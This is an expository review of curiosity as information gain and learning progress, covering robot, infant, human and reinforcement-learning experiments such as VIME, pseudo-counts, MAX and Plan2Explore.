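The agent also lacked a prior, which matters early on. It got no reward the first time it tried an action, whereas the Bayesian learns the most, on average, from the first toss of the coin. Suppose the coin lands heads and then tails. The agent's estimated chance of heads falls from 1 to 1/2, and the KL formula, which skips outcomes whose estimated probability had been zero, gives a reward of −0.5 bits. A Bayesian who started with the uniform prior would have gained 0.38 bits from the second toss.

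### A robot on a play mat

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, wanted a robot to progress from simple activities to harder ones without a programmer setting the order. They put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys that it could bite, bash or look at. Five numbers controlled how it turned its head, bashed with a leg, and crouched and bit, including the strength of a bash and the depth of a crouch. Three sensors detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in the robot's mouth, and whether something in front of it was swinging. The robot could not walk, and it was not programmed with any link between biting and toys.

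The program tried to predict what the sensors would report after each action. As examples accumulated, it split the possible situations into regions, each with its own predictor and list of past errors. Learning progress in a region was the average error about 15 examples earlier minus the current average error, each taken over about 25 examples. At each step the program sampled some possible actions and usually chose the one whose region had shown the most progress. About a third of the time it acted at random.

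Activities differ in difficulty, so a robot's errors fall sharply when it switches from a hard task to an easy one, even though it has learned nothing. Comparing errors only within a region prevents the program from rewarding the switch.

In one run, lasting most of a day, the robot took up its activities in this order:

1. It acted at random, since with a single region every action looked equally interesting.
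2. It stopped biting and bashing and just moved its head around.
3. It bit in all directions, without aiming at the toy it could bite.
4. It bashed, again without looking in any particular direction.
5. It moved its gaze around one of the toys, which came in and out of view.
6. It bit the toy that it could bite, and often succeeded.
7. It bashed the toy that it could bash, and often succeeded.

The researchers then recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, built a simulation from them, and ran it 200 times. The robot reached a period of frequent successful biting in every run and a period of successful bashing in 78% of them. In 34% of runs, it began with looking and went from aimless to aimed attempts at both biting and bashing. In a few runs, it took up bashing before biting.

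A simple explanation for the usual order is that looking takes two control numbers, biting three and bashing four. The play mat experiment also didn't compare learning progress with other signals, but another of their experiments did. A simulated robot on wheels could make sounds that affected a toy, and had to predict its distance from the toy. Low sounds made the toy move at random, high sounds made it jump to the robot, and with medium sounds the distance depended on how the robot drove. The robot that sought learning progress concentrated on the high sounds first and then the medium ones, and rarely made the low ones. It learned the medium case 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random. A robot that sought the largest errors spent its time in uninteresting situations.

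The program can measure progress only in activities it has already tried for a while, a limitation that Lindley's method does not share. Before making either toss, an inquirer with a prior can calculate that the first toss of a new coin has an expected information gain of 0.279 bits, more than another toss of a coin already tossed 100 times. Without something like a prior, the robot depended on its random actions to discover that an activity was worth pursuing.

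### Doing without a prior

Bayesian updating is rarely feasible for an agent that learns from camera images. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) concludes that information gain remains hard to estimate efficiently and to use in difficult tasks. Learning progress needs only a predictive model. It is closely related to the information gain from an outcome, which can also be written as the average of log₂(P(*o* | *h*) / P_old(*o*)) over the updated beliefs. Learning progress averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so for a Bayesian learner it is always at least as large as the information gain. In the later rows of the coin table it is nearly twice as large.

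This relation can fail when the learner is not Bayesian. Oudeyer and colleagues object that testing a model on the same event before and after learning does not work for programs that learn by storing examples. A program that memorises "toss 101 was heads" predicts that toss perfectly afterwards, so its learning progress is a full bit, the same as its surprise, and the noisy-television problem returns.

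Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* has an answer to this. The reward is compression progress, which is the number of bits by which learning shortens the agent's description of everything it has experienced:

reward = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

C is the number of bits needed to write down the model and correct its mistakes. Storing the result of a random toss in the model takes about as many bits as it saves in corrections, so memorising noise does not reduce C. In Schmidhuber's example, red boxes contain new patterns that are easy to learn and blue boxes contain white noise. The agent only has to learn to open the next red box.

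Compression progress also covers learning without new observations, which information gain omits. The digits of π pass ordinary statistical tests for randomness, yet a short program generates them all. Someone who notices that a list of digits they already have comes from π can shorten their description of it enormously. An ideal Bayesian would gain nothing at that moment, having already worked out every consequence of the data. People are not ideal Bayesians, so compression progress better fits their curiosity about a puzzle when they already have all the information needed to solve it. However, testing every new model on an entire history takes more computation as the history grows, and Schmidhuber's working systems used only parts of it.

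Another way to prevent memorising is to test the model on later events. Elmoznino and colleagues use a model that predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it and learns from them without changing its weights, as language models do. They calculate the reward by comparing the model's predictions of later outcomes with and without the observation. For the unknown coin, this calculation doesn't explicitly involve the coin's bias, but the reward still approaches the information gain of 0.279 bits as more tosses follow. The average reward for the first toss is 0.082 bits if one more toss follows, 0.223 if ten follow and 0.272 if a hundred follow.

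This reward works for the coin because one toss does not affect the next. But an agent that sees where a rolling ball is can better predict where the ball will be a moment later, even if it already knows everything about how balls roll. The agent is then rewarded as if it had learned something. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, in worlds where one state partly determines the next, no reward calculated from finitely many such predictions equals the information gain in every case.

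Hou and colleagues stay closer to Oudeyer's method but replace his regions with a second network. This network learns to estimate the model's error in each situation before the latest update, and the reward is that estimate minus the current error. On pure noise, the reward averages zero. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that the reward is at least a fixed fraction of the information gain and is zero only when the gain is zero. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but this bound alone does not guarantee that the more informative of two experiences gets the larger reward.

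### When predictions get worse

Learning progress, measured as the drop in error over time, is negative when errors rise. Suppose a coin has landed heads 100 times in a row and someone then swaps it for a fair one. Errors rise, so an agent that seeks falling errors would avoid the coin just when there is something new to learn. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that a rise in error should attract exploration as much as a fall does, whether the cause is a change in the task or the agent's own forgetting. Their evidence includes an experiment in which people made exploratory responses on 5% of trials in a stable task and on 40% a few trials after it changed.

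That result would also fit a preference for surprise or for information gain. The KL divergence is never negative, so it needs no absolute value. For the Bayesian with a uniform prior, a tail after 100 heads has a surprise of 6.7 bits and an information gain of 0.60 bits, while another head would have given an information gain of less than 0.0001 bits. After the tail, the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the coin rises, as it did when the 90% witness's second answer contradicted the first. Chartouny and colleagues are in effect asking for a measure of learning that behaves like the KL divergence and not like the fall in entropy. They also acknowledge that researchers have no agreed formula for learning progress.

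The absolute value of learning progress stays positive on average even on pure noise, because errors fluctuate and the absolute size of a fluctuation is always positive. Suppose a robot predicts 0.5 for a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. With averages over the windows that Oudeyer and colleagues used, its learning progress averages zero, but the absolute value averages about 15% of its typical error and does not shrink over time. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019), which distinguishes learning progress from the total amount of learning, warns that absolute values may reward a model for getting worse. An agent could earn one reward by forgetting a skill and another by relearning it.

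Schmidhuber's 1991 paper contains a version that largely avoids the first of these problems. A network learned the average change that training made to the world model's output in each situation, and the reward was the absolute value of that average. On noise, the changes go in both directions, so they cancel in the average.

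## What people and infants explore when no task is set

In the card task, the plankton experiment and Twenty Questions, the experimenter set a problem, so people may have sought information only to solve it. To study curiosity more directly, researchers let people and infants watch or play without rewarding them for what they learn. Theories based on prediction error, learning progress and information gain make competing predictions about where someone will look, how long they will stay and what they will turn to next.

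### Eye movements in front of a screen

People watching television move their eyes several times a second, usually without thinking about it. Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, proposed that the eyes go to whatever changes the viewer's beliefs most. They call this change Bayesian surprise and measure it by the KL divergence from prior to posterior. Despite the name, it is the information gain of an outcome, not its prediction error. For example, a shower of randomly coloured pixels keeps exciting the visual system's detectors but soon stops changing the viewer's beliefs.

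Eight people each watched some of 50 clips of crowded outdoor scenes, video games and television programmes, with four viewers per clip. An eye tracker recorded 10,192 gaze shifts. A program calculated the Bayesian surprise of each patch of the picture over time, along with five simpler measures, such as motion, local entropy and "saliency" (how far a patch stands out as an outlier). Bayesian surprise distinguished the places people looked at from random places nearly 20% better than saliency, the next best measure, and 60% better than entropy. About 72% of gaze shifts went to places more surprising than average, and the figure rose to 84% for places that all four viewers chose at the same time. Random shifts would probably have landed on such surprising places less than 50% of the time, because a few spots held most of the surprise.

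These results favour information gain over outlier detection as a predictor of gaze, but they don't show that the viewers wanted to learn anything. Sudden events change an observer's beliefs and may also be dangerous, so a reflex to look at them would help even an animal with no curiosity. The program also used none of the viewers' knowledge of the plot or the people on screen. The best predictor of one viewer's gaze was where the other three had looked.

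### A toy that may or may not be in the box

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven to eight months a series of animated boxes. Each box opened repeatedly to reveal either a toy or nothing, and the toy's chance of appearing varied between boxes. The scene ended when the infant looked away for a second. For every reveal, they calculated the prediction error of an ideal learner that, like the agent with the coin of unknown bias, starts by treating every chance of appearing as equally likely. If the toy has appeared four times in a row, a fifth appearance has a prediction error of 0.26 bits and an empty box 2.58 bits.

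Infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising, and least likely when its prediction error was about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 0.42. The effect in this experiment was small and only just statistically significant, with each standard deviation of squared prediction error raising the chance of looking away by 5%. In a second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes on the screen, the figure was 31%, or 43% when the ideal learner also tracked which toy tended to follow which. The analysis controlled for how long infants had been watching but not for differences between infants.

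A simple preference for information gain does not predict this pattern. In the example, the empty box gives the ideal learner 0.49 bits about the toy's chance of appearing, while a fifth appearance gives 0.02 bits. The empty box also leaves slightly more to learn from the next reveal (0.094 bits, compared with 0.087). An ideal learner seeking information would have no reason to turn away from the surprising event. Kidd and colleagues suggest that such events may take too much effort to encode, or may indicate that the sequence is unlearnable. The second suggestion could fit information gain if infants suspect that some sequences have no pattern, but the study's ideal learner model did not include that possibility.

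Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022), in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, report the same preference in rhesus monkeys that had no goal and received no reward for looking. *The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention* extends the work to sounds. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* lists similar findings in children and in adults looking at images.

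However, the level of complexity that counts as intermediate depends on the viewer. In *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes*, older infants looked longer at scenes with more edges, but younger infants and toddlers did not. The paper cites earlier work in which the upper limit of complexity that infants liked rose with age. A theory that predicts only a preference for the middle can therefore fit almost any result after the fact. Kidd and colleagues partly addressed this problem by calculating each event's predictability, although the peak at 1.25 bits still came from the data.

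As with the fair coin, prediction error can stay high when there is nothing left to learn. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* points out that children who attended only to the most surprising events could get stuck on random ones, such as the pattern of raindrops.

In 2020, Francesco Poli and three co-workers therefore tested information gain itself, using sequences of events that were uncertain but learnable. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) report in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* that infants tended to keep looking while the information gain was high and to turn away when they had nothing more to learn from a sequence. This is better evidence for information gain than the preference for moderate surprise. But the infants could only keep watching or stop, so the study could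 not show whether they would have sought out the more informative sequence.

### Four families of monsters

An early study found no evidence that learning progress guides adults' choice of activities. Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014) offered people 64 games of varying difficulty and asked how much they had improved at each. The answers were unrelated to what people played next. Players moved from easier games to harder ones and preferred games they had not tried. Poli and colleagues object that people may be poor judges of their own progress.

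Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, calculated learning progress from people's answers instead. On each turn, each of 382 online participants chose one of four families of monsters, saw a monster from it, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. In the second, they differed in two features but only one mattered, and in the third both mattered. In the fourth, the food was random.

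Participants tried each family 15 times and then chose freely for 250 turns. All received a flat payment of $1. The experimenters told 196 of them to learn as much as they could about all four families because they would be tested afterward, and gave the other 186 no goal.

| Family | Share of turns, no goal | Share of turns, test to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| Second | 21.4% | 19.3% |
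| Hardest learnable | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Random | 23.4% | 36.9% |

On average, neither group chose families the way an agent seeking learning progress would. People without a goal favoured the easiest family, and people expecting a test spent the most time on the unlearnable one. The latter group's choice was partly understandable, because the instructions asked them to learn about all four families and said only that a monster's appearance "might predict" its food. Even so, 88 of the 196 people expecting a test mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 people without a goal.

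Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices by giving every family a score:

score = *w*₁ × accuracy + *w*₂ × learning progress

The model calculates accuracy over the person's last 15 tries with that family, and learning progress as the change in accuracy between the earlier and later parts of those tries. It chooses families with higher scores more often. After a penalty for the extra parameter, the model with both terms fit best for 71% of the people expecting a test and 74% of the others.

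The fitted weights are weaker evidence that people seek progress. After rescaling, the average weight on learning progress was 0.079 for people without a goal and 0.062 for the rest. The standard deviation was above 0.6 in both groups, so a large minority probably tended to avoid families in which their accuracy was changing. The improved fit shows that progress affects people's choices, but it does not always attract them.

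Among people who chose mainly by learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought low accuracy. The second group also spent more of their time on the random family. Seeking learning progress thus seems to help people avoid the noisy-television problem, as it does robots. The comparison isn't randomised, though, since the researchers sorted people by the same choices that determined what they learned.

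### Hide-and-seek behind a hedge

Poli and colleagues studied separately when people leave an activity and what they choose next. In their game, 55 students could choose among three characters that hid behind a long hedge, and switch whenever they liked. A student clicked where they expected the character to reappear, then saw its actual position. One character's positions were widely scattered around a spot that seldom moved. Another kept close to a spot that moved often, and the third was in between. Students received no reward for good guesses.

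A model estimated learning progress on each turn as the previous error minus the current one, and it also detected when a character's favourite spot had moved. An increase of one standard deviation in progress made a student about 12% less likely to leave. Novelty had no reliable effect on leaving, but it influenced where students went next more than expected progress did. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for expected progress. The effect of novelty faded as the game went on. Students' guesses did not improve for the most scattered character, and it was the one they liked least.

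A single error often shrinks through luck, so a student who stayed after a better guess and left after a worse one would produce the first result without tracking learning. Expected progress is the latest error minus the error expected next, so it is highest for a character that has just been unusually hard to find. Students who seemed to follow expected progress may have been going back to characters they had just done badly on.

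### Past exposure and future need

These experiments found preferences for both novelty and middling difficulty. Dubey (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, derives both from one principle, that people are curious about whatever would most increase the usefulness of what they know. Dubey and Thomas Griffiths published a fuller version of the theory in 2020. Suppose that things of various kinds will come up in a person's future, each with a probability *p*, and that the person would respond correctly to each with a probability *c*. The usefulness of their knowledge is

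V = Σ *p* × *c*

More exposure to something raises *c*, but by less and less as *c* approaches 1. If the increase is proportional to 1 − *c*, the value of a little more exposure is proportional to *p* × (1 − *c*).

The best thing to explore depends on how future needs relate to past exposure. When they are unrelated, *p* is the same for familiar and unfamiliar things, so it is best to explore whatever the person knows least about. But past exposure often predicts future needs. For example, the words a child has heard most are the ones they are likely to hear again. If *p* is proportional to past exposure, something entirely new has little value because it will rarely come up, and something thoroughly familiar has little value because there is nothing left to learn about it.

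On these assumptions, exposure is proportional to ln(1/(1 − *c*)), which gives the following values.

| Chance of responding correctly (*c*) | Value if need is unrelated to exposure | Value if need is proportional to exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 63% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The last column matches much of Loewenstein's information-gap theory. Someone who knows nothing about a subject isn't curious about it, and curiosity grows as the gap narrows. The theory explains this by treating knowledge of a subject as a sign that the subject tends to come up. Unlike Loewenstein's theory, it predicts that curiosity peaks when *c* is 63% and then declines. Liquin cites several studies in which people were most curious about trivia questions when they were moderately confident of the answer. If need is the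 same for everything, the value is how fast *c* rises with exposure, which is a form of learning progress.

This is closer to Good's theorem than to Lindley's measure, because the value of knowledge is its average benefit across future uses. A bit of information about something that will never come up has no value. Dubey and Griffiths report experiments in which curiosity shifted as predicted when they changed the environment. Outside the laboratory, *p* is hard to measure, and anyone free to choose it could explain either preference.

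### Curves of middling smoothness

*Bayesian Expected Uncertainty Reduction (B-EUR) Model* (Honda, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2026) instead derives a preference for the middle from expected information gain. Forty-four adults explored hidden curves by choosing ten points, one at a time, and seeing the curve's height at each. The experimenters told them the aim was to enjoy the game.

In the model, expected information gain is highest for moderately smooth curves. One height on a jagged curve reveals little about the heights nearby, while a few looks at a very smooth curve reveal nearly all of it. The model also predicts more gain from curves with a larger vertical range, because their heights are easier to tell apart. People rated moderately smooth curves as the most worthwhile and enjoyable to explore, and chose them most often in a second experiment. They also chose curves with the larger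 range more often, but the range had no clear effect on how worthwhile or enjoyable they rated the curves.

A preference for moderate smoothness does not follow from information gain alone. The study drew its curves from a Gaussian process, a standard model of random curves for which the gain can be calculated exactly. By Lindley's third formula, the first look provides the same expected information about the whole curve however smooth it is, because the height at any one point is equally uncertain. Smoothness only makes later looks less informative. Honda and colleagues' model gives jagged curves a low value because it updates its beliefs point by point, so a look that affects few neighbouring points adds little value. This method does suit the participants' task, which was to predict the height at another point after ten looks.

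### Being curious and making an effort

Liquin found that people were no less curious about trivia answers that took more key presses to see. The third experiment tested whether people are less curious when they may never see the answer. Students saw an answer only if they solved a word puzzle in nine seconds, and they knew whether more than 70% or fewer than 30% of earlier participants had solved it. Trying a hard puzzle therefore had less than half the expected information gain of trying an easy one. Yet among students who had to attempt every puzzle, average curiosity was almost the same for easy puzzles (4.18 out of 7) and hard ones (4.17). Students who could skip puzzles attempted an average of 9.1 out of 10 easy ones and 8.0 out of 10 hard ones.

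Liquin tentatively suggests that curiosity tracks how much a person would learn if they got the answer, regardless of the obstacles to getting it. On that view, an account based on information gain needs one calculation for the feeling of curiosity, which would depend on the gain from seeing the answer, and another for the decision to pursue it, which would also depend on the chance of success and the effort required.

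Curiosity and willingness to work for an answer are still closely connected. In the second experiment, when people could decline to press the keys, they worked for 5% of the answers they had rated 1 for curiosity and 83% of those they had rated 7. Trivia questions are a narrow test, however. Real effort is often a sign that a subject is hard to learn, and Liquin expects it to affect curiosity in those cases.

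### News that people cannot use

The preference for useless information is harder to reconcile with a purely practical account. Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka showed in 2009 that monkeys waiting for either a large or a small drink preferred to see a cue that revealed which was coming, although it could not change the drink. In a later experiment, with Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden, monkeys gave up some of their water to see such a cue. Daniel Bennett and colleagues (2016) found that people would also give up part of their winnings to learn a lottery's result early, when they could do nothing about it. Liquin cites experiments in which people accepted electric shocks to satisfy their curiosity.

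By Good's theorem, information that cannot change a decision is worth nothing, so anyone who pays for it makes a loss. Expected information gain readily explains why someone would still pay to learn a lottery's result early, since the result removes all uncertainty about the lottery. Learning progress doesn't explain this, because a single lottery gives people nothing to practise. Dubey's theory could treat the behaviour as a habit that is usually useful. Early warning often helps outside the laboratory, and a monkey or a person may value it even when an experimenter has made it useless.

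### News that people would rather not hear

Information gain fails to explain why people sometimes turn information down. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017) asked representative samples of adults in Germany and Spain whether they would want to know about various future events. Between 85% and 90% did not want to know about bad events, such as when their partner would die. These answers were hypothetical, but people also avoid bad news when a real result is available. Charpentier, Bromberg-Martin and Sharot (2018) found that people were keener to learn a lottery's outcome when they might win money than when they might lose it.

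A 10% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing have the same entropy, 0.47 bits, so a theory based only on probabilities predicts equal curiosity about both. The generalised entropies of Crupi and colleagues can give a question a negative value, but they also don't depend on whether the news is good or bad.

Golman and Loewenstein's theory of information gaps can explain why people seek some information and avoid other information. It assumes that people care directly about what they believe, and that an open question draws attention to related beliefs. People therefore want to close a gap, but they avoid an answer that would make them dwell on something unpleasant. However, applying the theory requires specifying how pleasant each belief is and how much attention it receives, whereas calculating information gain requires only probabilities.

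The questions people post online also favour pleasant subjects. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Causal Curiosity from Prior Causal Belief Networks*, used a language model to find genuine "why" questions in post titles from 15 communities on Reddit, a discussion site. In the dating community, more than 18% of positive nouns appeared in such questions, compared with 10% of negative ones, and the share was also higher for positive nouns in nearly every other community. The questions were seldom about wholly unfamiliar things. On average, 92% of their nouns had appeared in the community's discussions of causes and effects in the previous three years. Some of this may reflect what people are willing to ask in public rather than what they want to know.

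## Information gain as a reward in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner observes its current state, picks an action, and receives a new state and sometimes a reward. Over many trials it adjusts its policy, the rule that selects its actions, to collect more reward. If rewards are rare, the learner has to find the first one by chance before it can improve. In *Model-Based Active Exploration*, Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018) used a chain of 50 states as a test. The agent starts next to the left end and has 59 moves per episode. It earns 1 point for staying at the right end and a thousandth of a point for staying at the left. An agent that chose directions at random would reach the right end about once in 50 billion episodes.

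An intrinsic reward for information gives the agent something to learn from while external rewards are absent. The agents of Storck and colleagues could count every transition because their worlds had at most 100 states. A simulated walking robot whose state and action take 26 numbers would need a table of 10²⁶ entries, even if each number were split into only ten ranges. Since 2016 researchers have therefore used neural networks in place of counts. These methods only approximate information gain, and the approximations affect what the agent seeks.

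### Changes in a network's beliefs

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, stayed close to Lindley's idea. Their agent has a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. An ordinary network has one number for each connection weight. Theirs has a bell curve for each weight, with a mean and a spread, and together the curves represent the agent's beliefs about how its world works. After each step the program estimates how the new observation would shift the curves, and pays the agent for the shift:

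total reward = outside reward + η × D(beliefs after ‖ beliefs before)

The number η sets the weight of curiosity in the total reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy on this total. The network learns at intervals from random samples of stored experience.

Houthooft and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks that gave a reward of 1 for success and nothing before that. A car had to escape a valley, a pole had to swing upright, and a cheetah had to run five units forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their controls almost never succeeded, and agents rewarded for prediction error also did badly. VIME succeeded in most cases. On a pole-balancing task whose reward already guided the agent to the solution, curiosity was unnecessary, and when η was too high the agent explored at the expense of the outside reward.

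VIME's beliefs are only approximate because it gives each weight an independent bell curve, whereas in a true posterior the weights would usually be correlated. In *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017), agents whose distribution could represent these correlations explored considerably better on all three tasks tested. The learning algorithm was the same, so the cruder posterior had hurt VIME's performance.

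Updating beliefs only at intervals creates a different error. Between updates, the program scores every observation against the same old beliefs, so it can reward the same information several times. If an agent tosses an unfamiliar coin ten times before updating its beliefs, each toss adds 0.279 bits of reward, for a total of 2.79 bits, although ten tosses together provide only 1.23 bits of information about the coin on average.

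The program also divides each reward by the typical size of recent ones. Suppose the agent is estimating a noisy quantity and already has *n* readings. The gain from another is roughly *e*²/(2*n*) in natural units, where *e* is the prediction error measured in standard deviations of the noise. The gain shrinks as *n* grows, but the division cancels the *n*. Once the agent knows every part of its world equally well, its reward is therefore proportional to squared prediction error, which does not shrink with more readings if they are noisy. The relative differences between gains, which remain after dividing, do not disappear in this example. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the division does no harm because the differences between gains disappear when the model is fully learned, but here that is true only of the absolute differences.

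### Counting screens that never repeat

An older way to encourage exploration is to count visits to each state and pay a bonus of 1/√N after N visits. This fails in video games, where the same screen rarely appears twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They used a density model, a program that gives each screen a probability based on the screens it has already processed. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model were simply counting, these would be N/*n* and (N + 1)/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the total number of screens. Solving for N gives

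N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If a screen's probability rises from 2% to 3%, its pseudo-count is 1.94, equivalent to having seen the screen about twice. A new room that resembles earlier rooms gets a pseudo-count above zero, even though its exact screen has never appeared.

Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a Bayesian mixture of density models,

information gain ≤ log(ρ′/ρ) ≤ 1/N

The middle term is learning progress. In the example it is 0.41 in natural units, and 1/N is 0.52. Their bonus is proportional to 1/√N, which also exceeds learning progress and shrinks more slowly than 1/N. The information here is about which screens appear, whereas VIME's is about the effects of actions.

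The slower decline of 1/√N matters because the error in an estimated average shrinks at the same rate. After 100 visits, 1/√N is 0.1 but 1/N is 0.01, so an agent whose bonus shrinks like 1/N may have lost nearly all its curiosity and still be wrong about which of two routes gives more reward. In 2009 Kolter and Ng showed that no agent whose bonus is at most a constant times 1/N can be guaranteed to find near-optimal behaviour in a reasonable time. Information gain falls at least that fast, so an agent that uses it as a bonus may explore too little.

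The most striking result came from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and seldom scores. Most earlier agents averaged close to zero. With the bonus, an agent learned to pass through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames. Across 60 Atari games, a standard algorithm failed to score 50% better than random play in 15, and adding the bonus reduced that number to 10.

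Pseudo-counts work only if the density model learns at the right speed. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) used neural networks for the density model, and its theory requires the learning rate to fall over time. If the model instead always moves 1% of the way towards the latest screen, a screen that makes up 2% of the agent's experience has a pseudo-count of about 2 even after thousands of appearances, so its bonus never fades. Conversely, a model that barely distinguishes new rooms from old ones gives a new room a high count and almost no bonus.

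These scores are now mainly of historical interest. A later program, Never Give Up, combined bonuses for novelty within the current episode and over the agent's lifetime. It became the basis of Agent57, which, according to Meng and Cui, explores Atari games well.

### Disagreement among models

VIME and pseudo-counts score an experience after the agent has had it. An agent therefore returns to a place because it was new last time, and has to unlearn the attraction once the novelty has worn off. Lindley's measure can be calculated before acting. Shyam and colleagues estimate it with an ensemble, a set of neural networks that learn to predict the next state from different samples of the agent's experience. For each state and action,

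expected information gain ≈ H(average prediction) − average H(each prediction)

BALD uses the same formula to choose photographs for labelling. If all the networks predict the same probabilities for the next state, as they should after long experience with a television showing static, the two terms are equal and the reward is zero.

Their program, MAX, repeats five steps:

1. It trains the ensemble on everything the agent has experienced.
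2. It simulates a world in which a randomly chosen network predicts each next state.
3. It trains a policy in that world, with the ensemble's disagreement as the reward.
4. The agent follows the policy in the real environment.
5. The program adds the results to the stored experience.

In the chain test, Shyam and colleagues also swapped the effects of "left" and "right" in about half the states. MAX tried every move within about 15 episodes, while two standard agents, one of them with a count-based bonus, had tried 40% of the moves after 60 episodes. MAX took longer when the left end became a trap with random effects, but it still explored the rest. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot controlled by MAX reached the far end in 40 episodes. By then, agents that scored experiences only after having them were about halfway. On simpler running tasks, random exploration was enough.

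MAX also rewards the same information twice. Its plans give a second visit to an uncertain state the same reward as the first, so in the chain it planned to loop between two uncertain states when it could have visited many. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) reports that MAX beat a rival bonus based on a discriminator network when it had 16 or more networks, but did significantly worse with small ensembles. The model in a robot's vision system often fills a whole graphics processor, so 16 copies would need about 16 processors.

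*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) made ensembles computationally practical for agents that learn from images. Its agent, Plan2Explore, has a single large world model that compresses each image into a short code. Five small networks predict the next code, and the reward is the variance of their predictions. The agent explored for 3.5 million steps without outside reward, then received a task and trained for it entirely inside its world model. The table gives its average scores, out of 1,000, on some of the 20 simulated tasks. The last column gives the scores of Dreamer, an agent that received the task's reward throughout.

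| Task | Plan2Explore | Prediction-error reward | Random exploration | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 784 | 496 | 1 | 889 |
| Pendulum, swing up | 793 | 57 | 17 | 829 |
| Quadruped, walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |
| Finger, turn (hard) | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |
| Average of all 20 | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |

Of these three reward-free methods, Plan2Explore scored highest on 10 tasks, prediction error on six, and random exploration on four. Plan2Explore therefore does better on average but not on every task, and each result comes from only three runs. Much of its advantage comes from planning. An agent with the same disagreement reward that could plan only one step ahead scored 9 on the cheetah task.

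The variance of the networks' predictions matches information gain only if the noise is the same everywhere. Suppose the noise in one reading has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in another, and the agent has seen each reading 100 times. The networks' predictions of the noisier reading will have about 100 times the variance, so the agent will get about 100 times the reward for observing it, though the agent has no more to learn from it than from the other. Sekar and colleagues point out that the disagreement eventually falls to zero, because every network converges on the same average, but the agent may spend a long time on noise before then.

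An agent rewarded for ensemble disagreement can also stop exploring too early. If all the networks share the same limitation, they can agree on a wrong prediction, like several straight lines fitted to measurements at the two ends of a curve. Disagreement would then be zero in the middle, where the agent most needs data.

*Learning to See through Action* (2026) extends the approach to perception. A robot uses a world model's curiosity signal to collect images for training its vision model, and the researchers judge the method mainly by how well the vision model reconstructs images it has not seen.

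### Adding information to standard algorithms

Many standard algorithms explore by choosing actions partly at random. Let Q be the total reward an agent expects after an action. In Boltzmann exploration, the probability of the action is proportional to exp(Q/α), where a higher α makes the choice more random. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, changed this to

P(action) ∝ exp(Q/α + I)

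where I is the expected information gain. If two actions promise equal reward and one would gain 1 more natural unit (1.44 bits), the agent picks it 73% of the time instead of half. For actions with the same information gain, the rule is the ordinary one.

Calculating I exactly is usually impossible, so they use an upper bound based on an ensemble:

I ≤ Σ log(1 + σ²(disagreement) / σ²(noise))

The sum runs over the numbers that describe the next state and the reward. As in Plan2Explore, the noise term is a constant. The learning algorithm also treats the bonus as a fixed property of each state and action, although the bonus shrinks with experience. The agent's estimates of future reward can therefore be out of date, and it may keep heading for places it has already learned about.

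Sukhija and colleagues added the bonus to four standard algorithms and set its weight automatically. Averaged over five runs, their versions outperformed the baselines across simulated robot tasks, including making a humanoid stand, walk and run using images alone. They also proved that when a simplified version makes repeated choices that don't change the state, its average loss per choice relative to the best option shrinks towards zero. The main practical difference from VIME is that they use ensembles instead of a bell curve over every network weight. Hou and colleagues describe the bell curves as computationally demanding and hard to scale to images.

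### Tests with a television

In 2018 Burda and colleagues ran a large-scale study of agents driven by prediction error. Shyam and colleagues summarise the study's finding as a correlation between curiosity and the designers' objectives in many environments. An agent can therefore do well in a game without ever receiving its score, but rewarding prediction error leaves it vulnerable to the noisy-television problem.

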